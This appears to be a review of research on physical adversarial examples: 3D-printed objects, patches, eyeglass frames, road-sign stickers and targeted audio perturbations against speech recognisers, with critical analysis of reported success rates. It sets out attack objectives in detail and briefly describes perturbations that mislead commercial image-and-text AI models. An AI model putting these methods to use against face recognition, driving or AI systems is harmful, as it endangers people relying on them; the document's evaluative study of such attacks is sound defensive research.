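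Some ranges of conditions are too wide for any perturbation to work across all of them. Adding a third view with the score (−1, 0)·δ creates such a range. Success in that view requires a negative change to the first pixel, but then the first view needs a negative change to the second pixel and the second view needs a positive one, so no δ of any size satisfies all three. Athalye's team gave an extreme example: if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no change the attacker makes to the image can reach the classifier.

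### What two printed objects can show

In simulation, an attacker can draw as many random views as they like from a known distribution and measure how often the attack works across them, but this doesn't show whether the simulation resembles a real camera and a real object. Printing the turtle tested that resemblance, and the attack still worked most of the time. One turtle is enough to answer yes to Lu's earlier question about viewpoints.

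The success also bears on a continuing dispute about colour. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* argues that attackers must optimise patches physically, because colours change even on an industrial printer costing about $35,000. The 3D printer used for the turtle also made large colour errors that varied between prints, but a rough simulation of them was enough for the attack to work. The errors probably made the perturbation more visible, since Athalye and his co-authors expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have allowed a less visible one.

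Two objects are far too few to estimate how often such attacks work in general. The turtle did better than the baseball, but the two differ in shape, target label and print, and any of these could explain the gap. If the turtle's photographs were independent random views, 82 successes out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 73% to 88%. But the photographer chose the viewpoints by hand, so even this range is weak evidence about all possible views and no evidence about a second print of the same turtle. The experiment also didn't test whether the attack transfers to other classifiers, because the team tested the photographs on the same classifier it had used to compute the texture.

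Public descriptions of the objects were less careful. In its announcement, *physical objects that fool neural nets*, labsix wrote that the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball an espresso "at every angle", but in its published counts, 18 turtle photographs and 41 baseball photographs received some other label.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle's texture was specific to one object and had to keep the turtle recognisable. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped both requirements. The attacker covers part of the scene with a printed sticker, called an adversarial patch, and leaves the rest unchanged. The patch is visible, can have any colours, and causes an error wherever someone places it.

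Let A(p, x, l, t) be the picture that results from applying a transformation t (rotation or rescaling) to the patch p and pasting it onto the image x at location l. The attacker chooses the patch that maximises the expected log-probability of the target label ŷ:

maximise E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], averaged over random images, locations and transformations

Brown's patch method modifies EOT by removing the colour penalty and averaging over background images as well as views. Earlier researchers had found "universal" perturbations that fool a classifier on many images, but those altered every pixel, and Athalye's team found in preliminary tests that they did not reliably work after transformations. Brown's patch had to work across both images and views, and with no limit on visibility, the optimisation could use patterns strong enough to do so.

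Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is more prominent to the network than any real object. An ImageNet picture may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to report the most prominent one. If they are right, an object detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find everything else.

"Adversarial Patch" tested the attack digitally on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. One version trained a single patch on all five models and averaged the success rate over them. A second trained and tested on one model, and a black-box version trained on four models and tested on the fifth. For each patch size, the paper pasted the patch at random locations on 400 randomly chosen test images. As a control, it pasted in a picture of a real toaster. This worked much less well than the optimised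 patches, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the classifier reported a toaster merely because one had been added to the picture.

The physical evidence is much more limited. The team printed a toaster patch on an ordinary colour printer and put it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. These percentages are the model's confidence in single photographs, not success rates. The team also filmed a demonstration but, unlike Athalye's team with the turtle, did not count successes over a set of physical trials. VGG16 was also one of the models they had used to design the patch.

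The patch worked to some extent on Demitasse, a phone app whose classifier the researchers had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested this might be because they had not restricted the patch to printable colours. They also advised readers who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Their claim that an attacker can use the patch without knowing the scene, camera angle or type of classifier is therefore better supported by the digital tests than by the printed sticker.

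The team optimised some patches to resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. These were weaker than undisguised patches but kept most of their strength. The team argued that an attacker may not need a disguise, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who do notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

### Newer models and harder measurements

Newer models remain vulnerable when an attacker can supply the image file. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed subtle perturbations on public image-and-text models and used them to mislead commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and model. Patches and objects must also work when captured by a camera, and recent tests of them use new designs rather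 than the original turtle or toaster.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches against vision transformers, which have replaced older convolutional networks in many vision systems. They fine-tuned four of these models to tell pictures of people from other pictures, then used EOT with simulated fabric creases to train a patch against each. The patches made the models miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The most resistant model had been trained on a larger image collection than an otherwise similar one, which missed 66.40%. The tests used only digital images. The patches were also 30% to 60% of the image size, so some of the errors may simply come from covering the person.

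For *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang used EOT to optimise targeted patches against a vision transformer. They printed the patches, attached them to seven objects such as a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. The patches produced the target label in 45.26% of photographs, but the rate varied widely with distance and angle. Within a metre, it was 62.57% at angles within 15 degrees and 0.19% at 45 degrees or more. Between one and three metres, it was 66.89% at those steep angles, so angle alone doesn't explain the failures. Beyond three metres, it fell to between 20% and 25%.

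Yuan and Zhang also checked how well the usual simulation predicted these results. They warped the flat patch to fit each camera position and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. This predicted an overall success rate of 51.72%, close to the real rate. For close views at steep angles, it predicted 59.85%, but the printed patch almost never worked there. When Yuan and Zhang instead built the patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene, the prediction for those views was 0%. A pasted patch can keep a nearly frontal appearance that a real one loses when a camera sees it from the side. EOT optimises for whatever its simulation contains, so such errors can affect the design of a patch as well as its evaluation.

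They then used their reconstructions to compare ways of designing patches in 59 further scenes. Patches made without EOT almost never succeeded from views other than the one they were designed for. Simulating only blur, noise and compression, or only a low-quality camera, helped very little. Nearly all the improvement came from simulating geometric changes: cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scale. Widening the range of these changes helped up to a point, but brought no consistent gain beyond it.

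Physical tests are often too small to check a simulated success rate. In the aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal on a vehicle's roof, seen from nearly overhead, had a simulated success rate of 12.1%. The team printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and obtained 21 usable pairs of clean and altered photographs at simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attacks succeeded. A true success rate of 13.3% would still produce no successes in 21 independent trials 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with both a complete failure to transfer and the full simulated rate.

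Shrestha's team also repeated every digital test with a control decal of the same size. Against object detectors, the control alone accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Brown's toaster picture served a similar purpose. An attack success rate reported without such a control may mostly measure the effect of sticking anything on the object.

Patches are also difficult to compare under the same conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests as often unsystematic and proposes a laboratory set-up with life-sized cardboard figures and a digital screen. The screen shows each patch at the same position, size and angle under controlled light. This makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out the effects of printing.

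The closest modern counterpart to the turtle is *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The robot simulator provides no gradient for an object's colours, so *Tex3D* draws the target object in a second, differentiable renderer and pastes it into the simulated scene, much as Athalye's team worked around their own renderer. It averages over viewpoints, poses, distances and lighting, and gives extra weight to critical moments such as the grasp.

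In simulation, the textures raised the average task failure rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 24.1% to 88.1%. Repainting the objects in plain colours or adding random noise raised the failure rate by at most 9 percentage points on any set of tasks. The team then 3D-printed the objects and ran each task 100 times with a robot arm and a single camera. The robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the adversarial textures, compared with 49.8% to 56.6% for flat patches trained with EOT and 40.8% to 50.8% for flat patches trained without it. Any failure to complete the task counted, which is an easier goal for an attacker than making a classifier label a turtle as a rifle.

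Chen and Huang's team also tested transfer, which the turtle experiment had left out. In simulation, textures optimised on one of four models raised failure rates on another by 16 to 67 percentage points. The increases were largest between models of the same family.

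## Lab and drive-by tests of stickers, signs and eyeglass frames

Athalye's turtle and Brown's toaster patch were new objects made to demonstrate a method. An attacker who wants to mislead a particular system usually has to alter something that already exists, such as a road sign or their own face, without making bystanders suspicious. Researchers first tried this on face recognition in 2016, and then on road signs, which they photographed from set distances and angles and filmed from moving cars.

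### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) made a face-recognition network misidentify people in digital images by changing the pixels of their faces by an average of 1.7 levels. Nobody could paint such a small change onto a real face, and printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, 13 times the size of the perturbation. The team therefore restricted the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, and let the colours there change much more. They printed the front of the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 and attached the printout to real glasses. Glasses also give the wearer deniability, since many people wear them.

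To find the colours for impersonating a chosen person, they solved

minimise Σ loss(x + δ, target) + κ₁·TV(δ) + κ₂·NPS(δ), summed over photographs x of the wearer

The loss is low when the network identifies the wearer as the target. Summing it over about 30 photographs favours a pattern that works despite small changes in pose and expression. Because glasses slip, the team also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step. If the wearer only wants to avoid recognition, the first term is instead low when the network fails to identify them correctly.

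TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colour changes from one pixel to the next. Each pixel contributes the square root of the sum of its squared differences from the pixels below and to the right. A pixel with a value of 100 contributes 5 if those neighbours are 103 and 104, and 50 if they are 130 and 140. Cameras reproduce sharp jumps between adjacent pixels poorly, so a smooth pattern is more likely to survive being photographed.

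NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a pixel of colour p̂, it multiplies the distances to every printable colour p:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|

A pixel's score is the product of its distances from the printable colours. If a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores zero because one of its distances is zero. A pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Sharif's team found the printable colours by printing a large palette and photographing it, then reduced the result to 30 representative colours to save computation. Printers also reproduce even printable colours inexactly, so the team replaced each colour in the finished design with the one whose printed version came closest to it.

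Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They attacked two networks that the team had adapted from a published face-recognition model, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while varying their pose slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. In the last column of the table, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that an operator might reasonably set (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

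| Wearer | People known to the network | Avoided recognition | Target | Recognised as target | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97.22% | The man aged 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
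| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The success of an impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. An attacker who succeeds in one photograph out of six could still get past a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the threshold completely blocked both weak impersonations. The 24-year-old man also needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, for both his attacks on the smaller network. He never avoided recognition with the ordinary frames. Sharif and his co-authors suspected that this network associated glasses with him, because he was the only one of its ten people who wore them in the training photographs.

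The networks recognised all three people in every clean photograph, but the wearers didn't have the printed frames on in those pictures, so the test can't show how often frames with an arbitrary pattern would have hidden them. This matters because randomly coloured glasses, added digitally, immediately fooled the commercial service Face++ on several images. Impersonation is better evidence for the method, especially against the larger network, since a random pattern would rarely produce one chosen identity out of 143. The team also achieved four impersonations on Face++ without knowing its parameters, averaging 25 to 134 queries each, but only with image files. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues again designed eyeglasses for both hiding and impersonation, and argued that such attacks were more dangerous than earlier work had suggested.

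### Stickers on road signs

Sharif's wearers stood still in steady light, whereas a car's camera sees a road sign from a constantly changing distance and angle. Eykholt and colleagues designed their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, for those conditions. It looks for the perturbation δ that will

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ], averaged over images xᵢ of the sign

M is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may place a sticker and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes any change outside that area, including changes to the background. The mask can also give the stickers the shape of graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. The first term penalises large changes within the mask, and a larger λ makes these changes subtler. The second term is Sharif's printability score.

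To decide where to put the mask, Eykholt's team first ran the optimisation over the whole sign and measured the size of δ by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Changing one pixel by 4 gives the same L1 norm as changing four pixels by 1 each, so the optimiser can concentrate on the few pixels that matter most. The team put the mask over those areas and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares. The single large change still has an L2 norm of 4, but the four small ones have a norm of only 2, so the second run tends to spread the change across the sticker.

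In the last term, J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the attacker's target label y*. As in EOT, the attack averages this loss over many conditions. Athalye's team simulated every view, but Eykholt's team photographed real signs at various distances, angles and light levels, because a simulation may miss subtle physical effects. They then added synthetic crops, brightness changes and spatial shifts. The function Tᵢ fits the sticker to each photograph, so if the sign is tilted in photograph i, Tᵢ tilts the sticker too.

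The team built both classifiers it attacked. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one other layer, distinguishes 17 kinds of US sign, and was 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German dataset in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and was 95.7% accurate. Both take images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

In the lab tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions. They used five angles from 0 to 60 degrees at 5 feet (1.5 metres), three angles up to 30 degrees at 10 feet, and angles of 0 and 15 degrees at both 15 and 20 feet. At 25, 30 and 40 feet (up to 12 metres), they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and had correctly classified a clean sign from the same position. It classified the clean signs correctly from all 15 positions.

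For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour (32 kilometres per hour) and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Lab positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
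| Faded arrow on a printed right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | not tested |
| Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

The black and white stickers succeeded from every position in the lab, but sometimes by a narrow margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31, while at 40 feet the probabilities were 0.68 and 0.14. The graffiti-style stickers also did worse close up, failing from five of the eight positions within 10 feet and succeeding from all seven farther away. A different choice of positions would therefore have given a noticeably different success rate for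 the same stickers.

The drive-by percentages come from few frames. If the phone recorded 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 20 miles per hour would cover 250 feet in about 8.5 seconds and yield roughly 25 sampled frames. Neighbouring frames of one approach look much alike, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate trials. The team found, though, that sampling every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

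Manual cropping gave the attacker a bigger advantage, mainly in controlling which wrong label the classifier gave. The researchers cropped every photograph by hand so that the altered signs matched the clean images they had used to design the attack. When they later cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN, down from 100%, and 60% of the time on GTSRB-CNN, down from 80%. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN 100% of the time.

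Two further tests used Inception v3, a larger model that the team had not built. A sticker on a microwave made the model label it a phone from nine of ten positions, at distances up to 20 feet. A sticker on a coffee mug made the model label it a cash machine from 10 of 14 positions, all within 32 inches (81 centimetres). These results suggest that the method can work on more than small sign classifiers, although Inception v3 is still a classifier and the attacker again knew its parameters.

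### The dispute over detectors

None of these tests required the model to locate the sign in the image. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's team had published. Both detectors found the poster and sticker signs about as well as they found real ones.

In addition to their objections about cropping and shifting boxes, Lu's team argued that resolution mattered. Almost every pixel in a tightly cropped 32 by 32 image belongs to the sign, so an attacker may need to change relatively few of them, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. They also acknowledged that Eykholt's team had not set out to attack a detector.

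Both groups announced attacks on detectors that December. Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and marked the signs' eight corners by hand in selected frames. Using 12 of the videos, they searched for a single pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's "stop sign" score across all the selected frames. The three patterns they produced this way all reliably fooled the detector when pasted into video.

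They then printed the three patterns, stuck them on a real 30-inch sign and drove past. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The detector missed the sign with the third, much more extreme pattern, but the team conceded that poor contrast with the tree behind the sign may have helped.

The other announcement, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), described stickers for a real stop sign. In a short video, YOLO v2 detected the sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake. The researchers gave no success rates and withheld the algorithm.

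*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), later reported the method and frame counts. YOLO v2 predicts five boxes from each of its 361 grid cells, or 1,805 in all. The attack repeatedly finds the box with the highest "stop sign" probability and lowers that probability, until every box is below the detection threshold.

The team's first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. Penalising the size of the perturbation also produced blocky patterns that were less effective from a distance, so the team penalised total variation instead, as Sharif's team had done for glasses.

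To test the attack, the researchers filmed the sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They designed the patterns on YOLO v2 and tested whether the same patterns also worked against Faster R-CNN.

| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
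| Full-size poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Two rectangular stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These figures showed that a physical object could be hidden from a detector, but they probably overstate how often the pattern caused a miss. The team reported no matching count for a clean sign, and the videos include frames in which part of the sign was already out of view. Faster R-CNN also used a detection threshold of 80%, so a stop sign that it found with 79% confidence counted as missed. Even with this threshold, the stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one outdoor frame in five. The researchers left moving vehicles for future work.

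They also tried the opposite, an appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that isn't there. They stuck several copies of a printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary and attributed the wide range to having simulated fewer conditions when designing the patch.

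In *ShapeShifter*, from April 2018, Chen and colleagues tried to make Faster R-CNN report a stop sign as an object of their choosing, such as a person or a sports ball. The detector discards redundant regions before labelling the rest, and that selection has no useful gradient. At each step, the attack therefore ran the detector to get its selected regions, treated them as fixed, and lowered the average loss for the target label over all of them. It used EOT to vary the sign's size, position and rotation against different backgrounds.

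Keeping the altered sign close to the original in overall pixel distance didn't work well, because patterns strong enough to survive printing made the sign hard for people to recognise. Chen's team solved this by changing only the red area and leaving the white letters intact, which allowed a stronger pattern on a sign that people could still read. They printed whole signs and photographed them indoors from 5 to 40 feet at angles up to 60 degrees. The strongest "person" pattern succeeded 87% of the time. Success required "person" to score higher than every other detection, including "stop sign", with a confidence of at least 30%.

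This is stronger evidence about labels than the earlier frame counts, because a poor view of the sign might make a detector miss it but is unlikely to make it detect a person. Chen's team also filmed the signs through a windscreen with an iPhone 8 Plus and reported that Faster R-CNN consistently misclassified them as other objects. However, they knew the detector's parameters and replaced the whole face of the sign. They did not establish whether the method would work without knowing the parameters.

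In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé extended hiding attacks from signs to people by printing a patch that a person could hold in front of their body to avoid detection by YOLO v2.

### Sign attacks from 2025

Some recent tests are less realistic than those of 2018. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a plain black or white rectangle that would cause an error when placed at the same spot on any sign. For safety and legal reasons, they edited Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign instead of altering physical signs. The classifier was again LISA-CNN.

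Their search needed only the classifier's outputs. It tried rectangles from 5% to 50% of the sign's width and height at every position that fitted on all three signs. With one or two stickers in the best positions, LISA-CNN misread the signs in all but two cases, most often as a pedestrian crossing. The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign, about a fifth of the area of a square sign, and produced an average confidence of over 80% in the wrong label. Larger black stickers generally produced higher confidence in the wrong label, as expected if they worked largely by covering the sign. White stickers became less effective beyond a certain size, which covering alone doesn't explain. The test used only three edited images, which are too few to support the claim that the stickers work on any sign.

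Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, printed their attack. They argued that stickers over a sign's numbers or symbols attract attention because drivers look there, so they put the perturbation in a thin ring around the edge. The ring covered less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network generated the ring's pattern, with penalties for colours and textures that stood out from the sign.

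They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a Xiaomi 14 phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. If a sign filled the width of the sheet, it would look as large from 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre stop sign does from about 5.4 metres. The team cropped the photographs before classifying them, so the classifier didn't have to find the sign, as was also true in the 2017 sticker tests.

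The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier it was designed for, a version of GTSRB-CNN. The same prints fooled three other classifiers 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. All four classified the clean prints correctly under the same conditions, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain these errors. The transfer rates are optimistic, though, because the team printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests. Success on the original classifier fell with distance, even over this short range.

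*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger physical test, which used an appearing attack. An image generator made pictures that look like street art or advertisements but that a detector detects as a particular road sign. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The optimisation rewarded detection by YOLO v5, and a separate term penalised obvious clues such as the word "STOP".

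Ma's team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, from several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night. Overall, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The average conceals a large difference between the two signs they tested:

| Sign reported | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
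| Speed limit 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster also worked on detectors that the team had not used to design it. In sunlight and from straight ahead, its success rate across all distances was 64% on YOLO v4, 81% on the newer YOLO v11 and 100% on Faster R-CNN. Distance mattered most for YOLO v4, which detected the false sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres.

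The team compared their method with earlier appearing attacks mainly in simulation, pasting the pictures onto various backgrounds at random sizes and angles in 1,000 cases. An older method that optimised individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, the detector it was optimised against, but no more than 20.4% of the time on any of seven others. The new pictures averaged 82.7% over all eight, probably because the generator produces recognisable shapes and textures, which different detectors respond to in similar ways, whereas fine pixel patterns depend on the details of one network. In physical tests on YOLO v3, the older method worked only within about 15 metres, while the new one worked from as far as 30 metres, even though the team had designed its pictures on a different detector.

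People may also see those shapes as a sign. Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants whether each picture contained a real sign, and 21% said yes for the new attack, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Those 21% made the same mistake as the detector. Only 41% of participants thought the attack picture was something they might come across in daily life.

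## Speech attacks tested as audio files and in simulated rooms

By the end of 2017, researchers had fooled sign classifiers with printed stickers, but nobody had altered an ordinary recording so that a neural speech recogniser transcribed it as any sentence they chose. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018, though their attack worked only on audio files. They noted that the best earlier method, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Over the next year or so, researchers made such attacks harder to hear and tested whether they still worked with simulated room echoes.

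### Why a sentence is harder to target than a label

A speech recogniser with a small vocabulary is much like an image classifier. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (*Did you hear that?*, 2018) attacked one that sorts one-second clips into words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their genetic algorithm added faint random noise to many copies of a clip, kept the copies that scored highest for the target word, mixed them and repeated the process. It needed only the model's output probabilities, yet it produced the target word in 87% of 4,500 attempts.

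This approach works less well on whole sentences. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran the same algorithm on seven full-sentence recognisers. They thought it would be too difficult to make the recognisers output a chosen sentence this way, so they tried only to cause errors of any kind. Even then, the algorithm raised the word error rate (WER) by only about 8 to 20 percentage points.

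Part of the difficulty is the number of possible outputs. With 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the blank) and 50 frames per second, DeepSpeech has 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², possible symbol sequences for one second of audio, whereas an ImageNet classifier has a thousand labels. The attacker also doesn't know which frame should carry which letter. The word "lock" could start in frame 3 or frame 30, and its "o" could last two frames or ten, so it isn't obvious which letter's probability to raise in frame 17. DeepSpeech's network is also recurrent, so it carries information from each frame to the next. Changing the sound in one frame therefore alters the outputs for later frames and may spoil a letter that was already right.

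### The CTC loss

DeepSpeech's developers had already faced the alignment problem in training, because a transcript doesn't record when the speaker said each letter. To handle it, they used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that collapse to the right phrase. If a dash marks a blank, a a b – – b collapses to "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

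Suppose a clip has three frames and the recogniser knows only n, o and the blank. It gives these three symbols probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the third. Five sequences collapse to "no":

| Frames 1 to 3 | Probability |
|---|---|
| n n o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| n o o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| n o – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
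| n – o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| – n o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |

The probability of "no" is their sum, 0.519. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here 0.66, and it approaches zero as the phrase becomes certain:

CTC loss = −log Σ ∏ᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ), summed over all sequences π that collapse to the phrase

Here yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns in frame i to πᵢ, the symbol at that position in the sequence π. A real recording has far too many sequences to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. Engineers train the network by adjusting it to lower this loss for the correct transcript, while an attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the recording to lower the loss for a false one. The attacker doesn't have to choose the timing of the letters, because the sequences that are already most likely contribute the most to the sum and so have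 the most influence on the gradient.

### From one recording to any sentence

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation δ that would make DeepSpeech transcribe the recording x + δ as a target phrase t. A transcript changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't work directly with the condition that it must equal t. They put the CTC loss in its place:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

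The first term keeps the perturbation small overall, and c sets how much weight the target phrase gets. The limit τ applies to the loudest sample of the perturbation, compared with the loudest sample of the recording. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Set a generous limit τ and compute the loss for the whole recording.
2. Work backwards through the network and the feature calculation to find how each audio sample affects the loss.
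3. Adjust all the samples at once, keeping the perturbation within τ.
4. Once the attack has found a solution, lower τ and continue until it can't find another.

They tried this on the first 100 test recordings in Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen false transcripts for each. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the false transcript exactly. All the attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 decibels (dB).

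Because Carlini and Wagner defined the loudness of a sample as 20·log₁₀ of its value, their mean distortion of −31 dB is an amplitude ratio of 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%. If the loudest sample in a recording has a value of 10,000, the largest change to any sample is about 280. The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, or from 0.6% to 18%, so some attacks were much louder than the mean. They also described the altered waveforms as over 99.9% similar to the originals, which fits the squared ratio, 0.08%, better than the ratio itself.

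The necessary distortion depended on the task:

| Task | Distortion | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to any sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to any sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to no transcript at all | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

If the recogniser already reads "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still pushes the first three letters to become more certain. Carlini and Wagner's refined loss avoids this. They fixed the letter timing found by a first successful attack, then ran a second attack in which a frame stops contributing to the loss once its target symbol scores highest. The resulting perturbation was quieter, but it was guaranteed to work only against a greedy decoder. A beam-search decoder often produced a transcription closer to the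 target than to the original, but not the exact target phrase.

Making the system transcribe speech as silence took the least distortion, which helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. They contain more sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a subsequence that nearly matches the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create letters that weren't in the original speech.

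### Why a single step failed

The fast gradient sign method, which had fooled image classifiers in one step, could make a speech recogniser err but couldn't make it output a target phrase. Carlini and Wagner compared the method with moving in a straight line from the original recording to an adversarial example they had already found. Moving in the gradient-sign direction lowered the CTC loss faster at first, but the loss then levelled off. The recogniser output the target phrase only when the loss was below 10. They attributed the method's failure to the feature calculation and the many recurrent steps, which make the output far from linear in the audio samples.

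This suggested that attacks would be less likely to work when played aloud. In Kurakin's photographs, coarse single-step perturbations had survived best and finely tuned iterative ones worst, and producing a target sentence in speech seemed to require fine tuning. The speech perturbations did prove fragile, since random noise too faint to change the transcript of a normal recording was enough to remove the attacker's phrase.

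Carlini and Wagner could make an attack survive a known disturbance by making its perturbation louder. They used EOT, the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle, to make an example withstand random noise at −30 dB, which raised the distortion by about 10 dB, or to about three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, they computed gradients as if compression left the signal unchanged, as Xu's team later did for printing. This raised the distortion by about 15 dB, or to between five and six times the amplitude. None of their examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and they left that problem to others.

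### The same attack on newer recognisers

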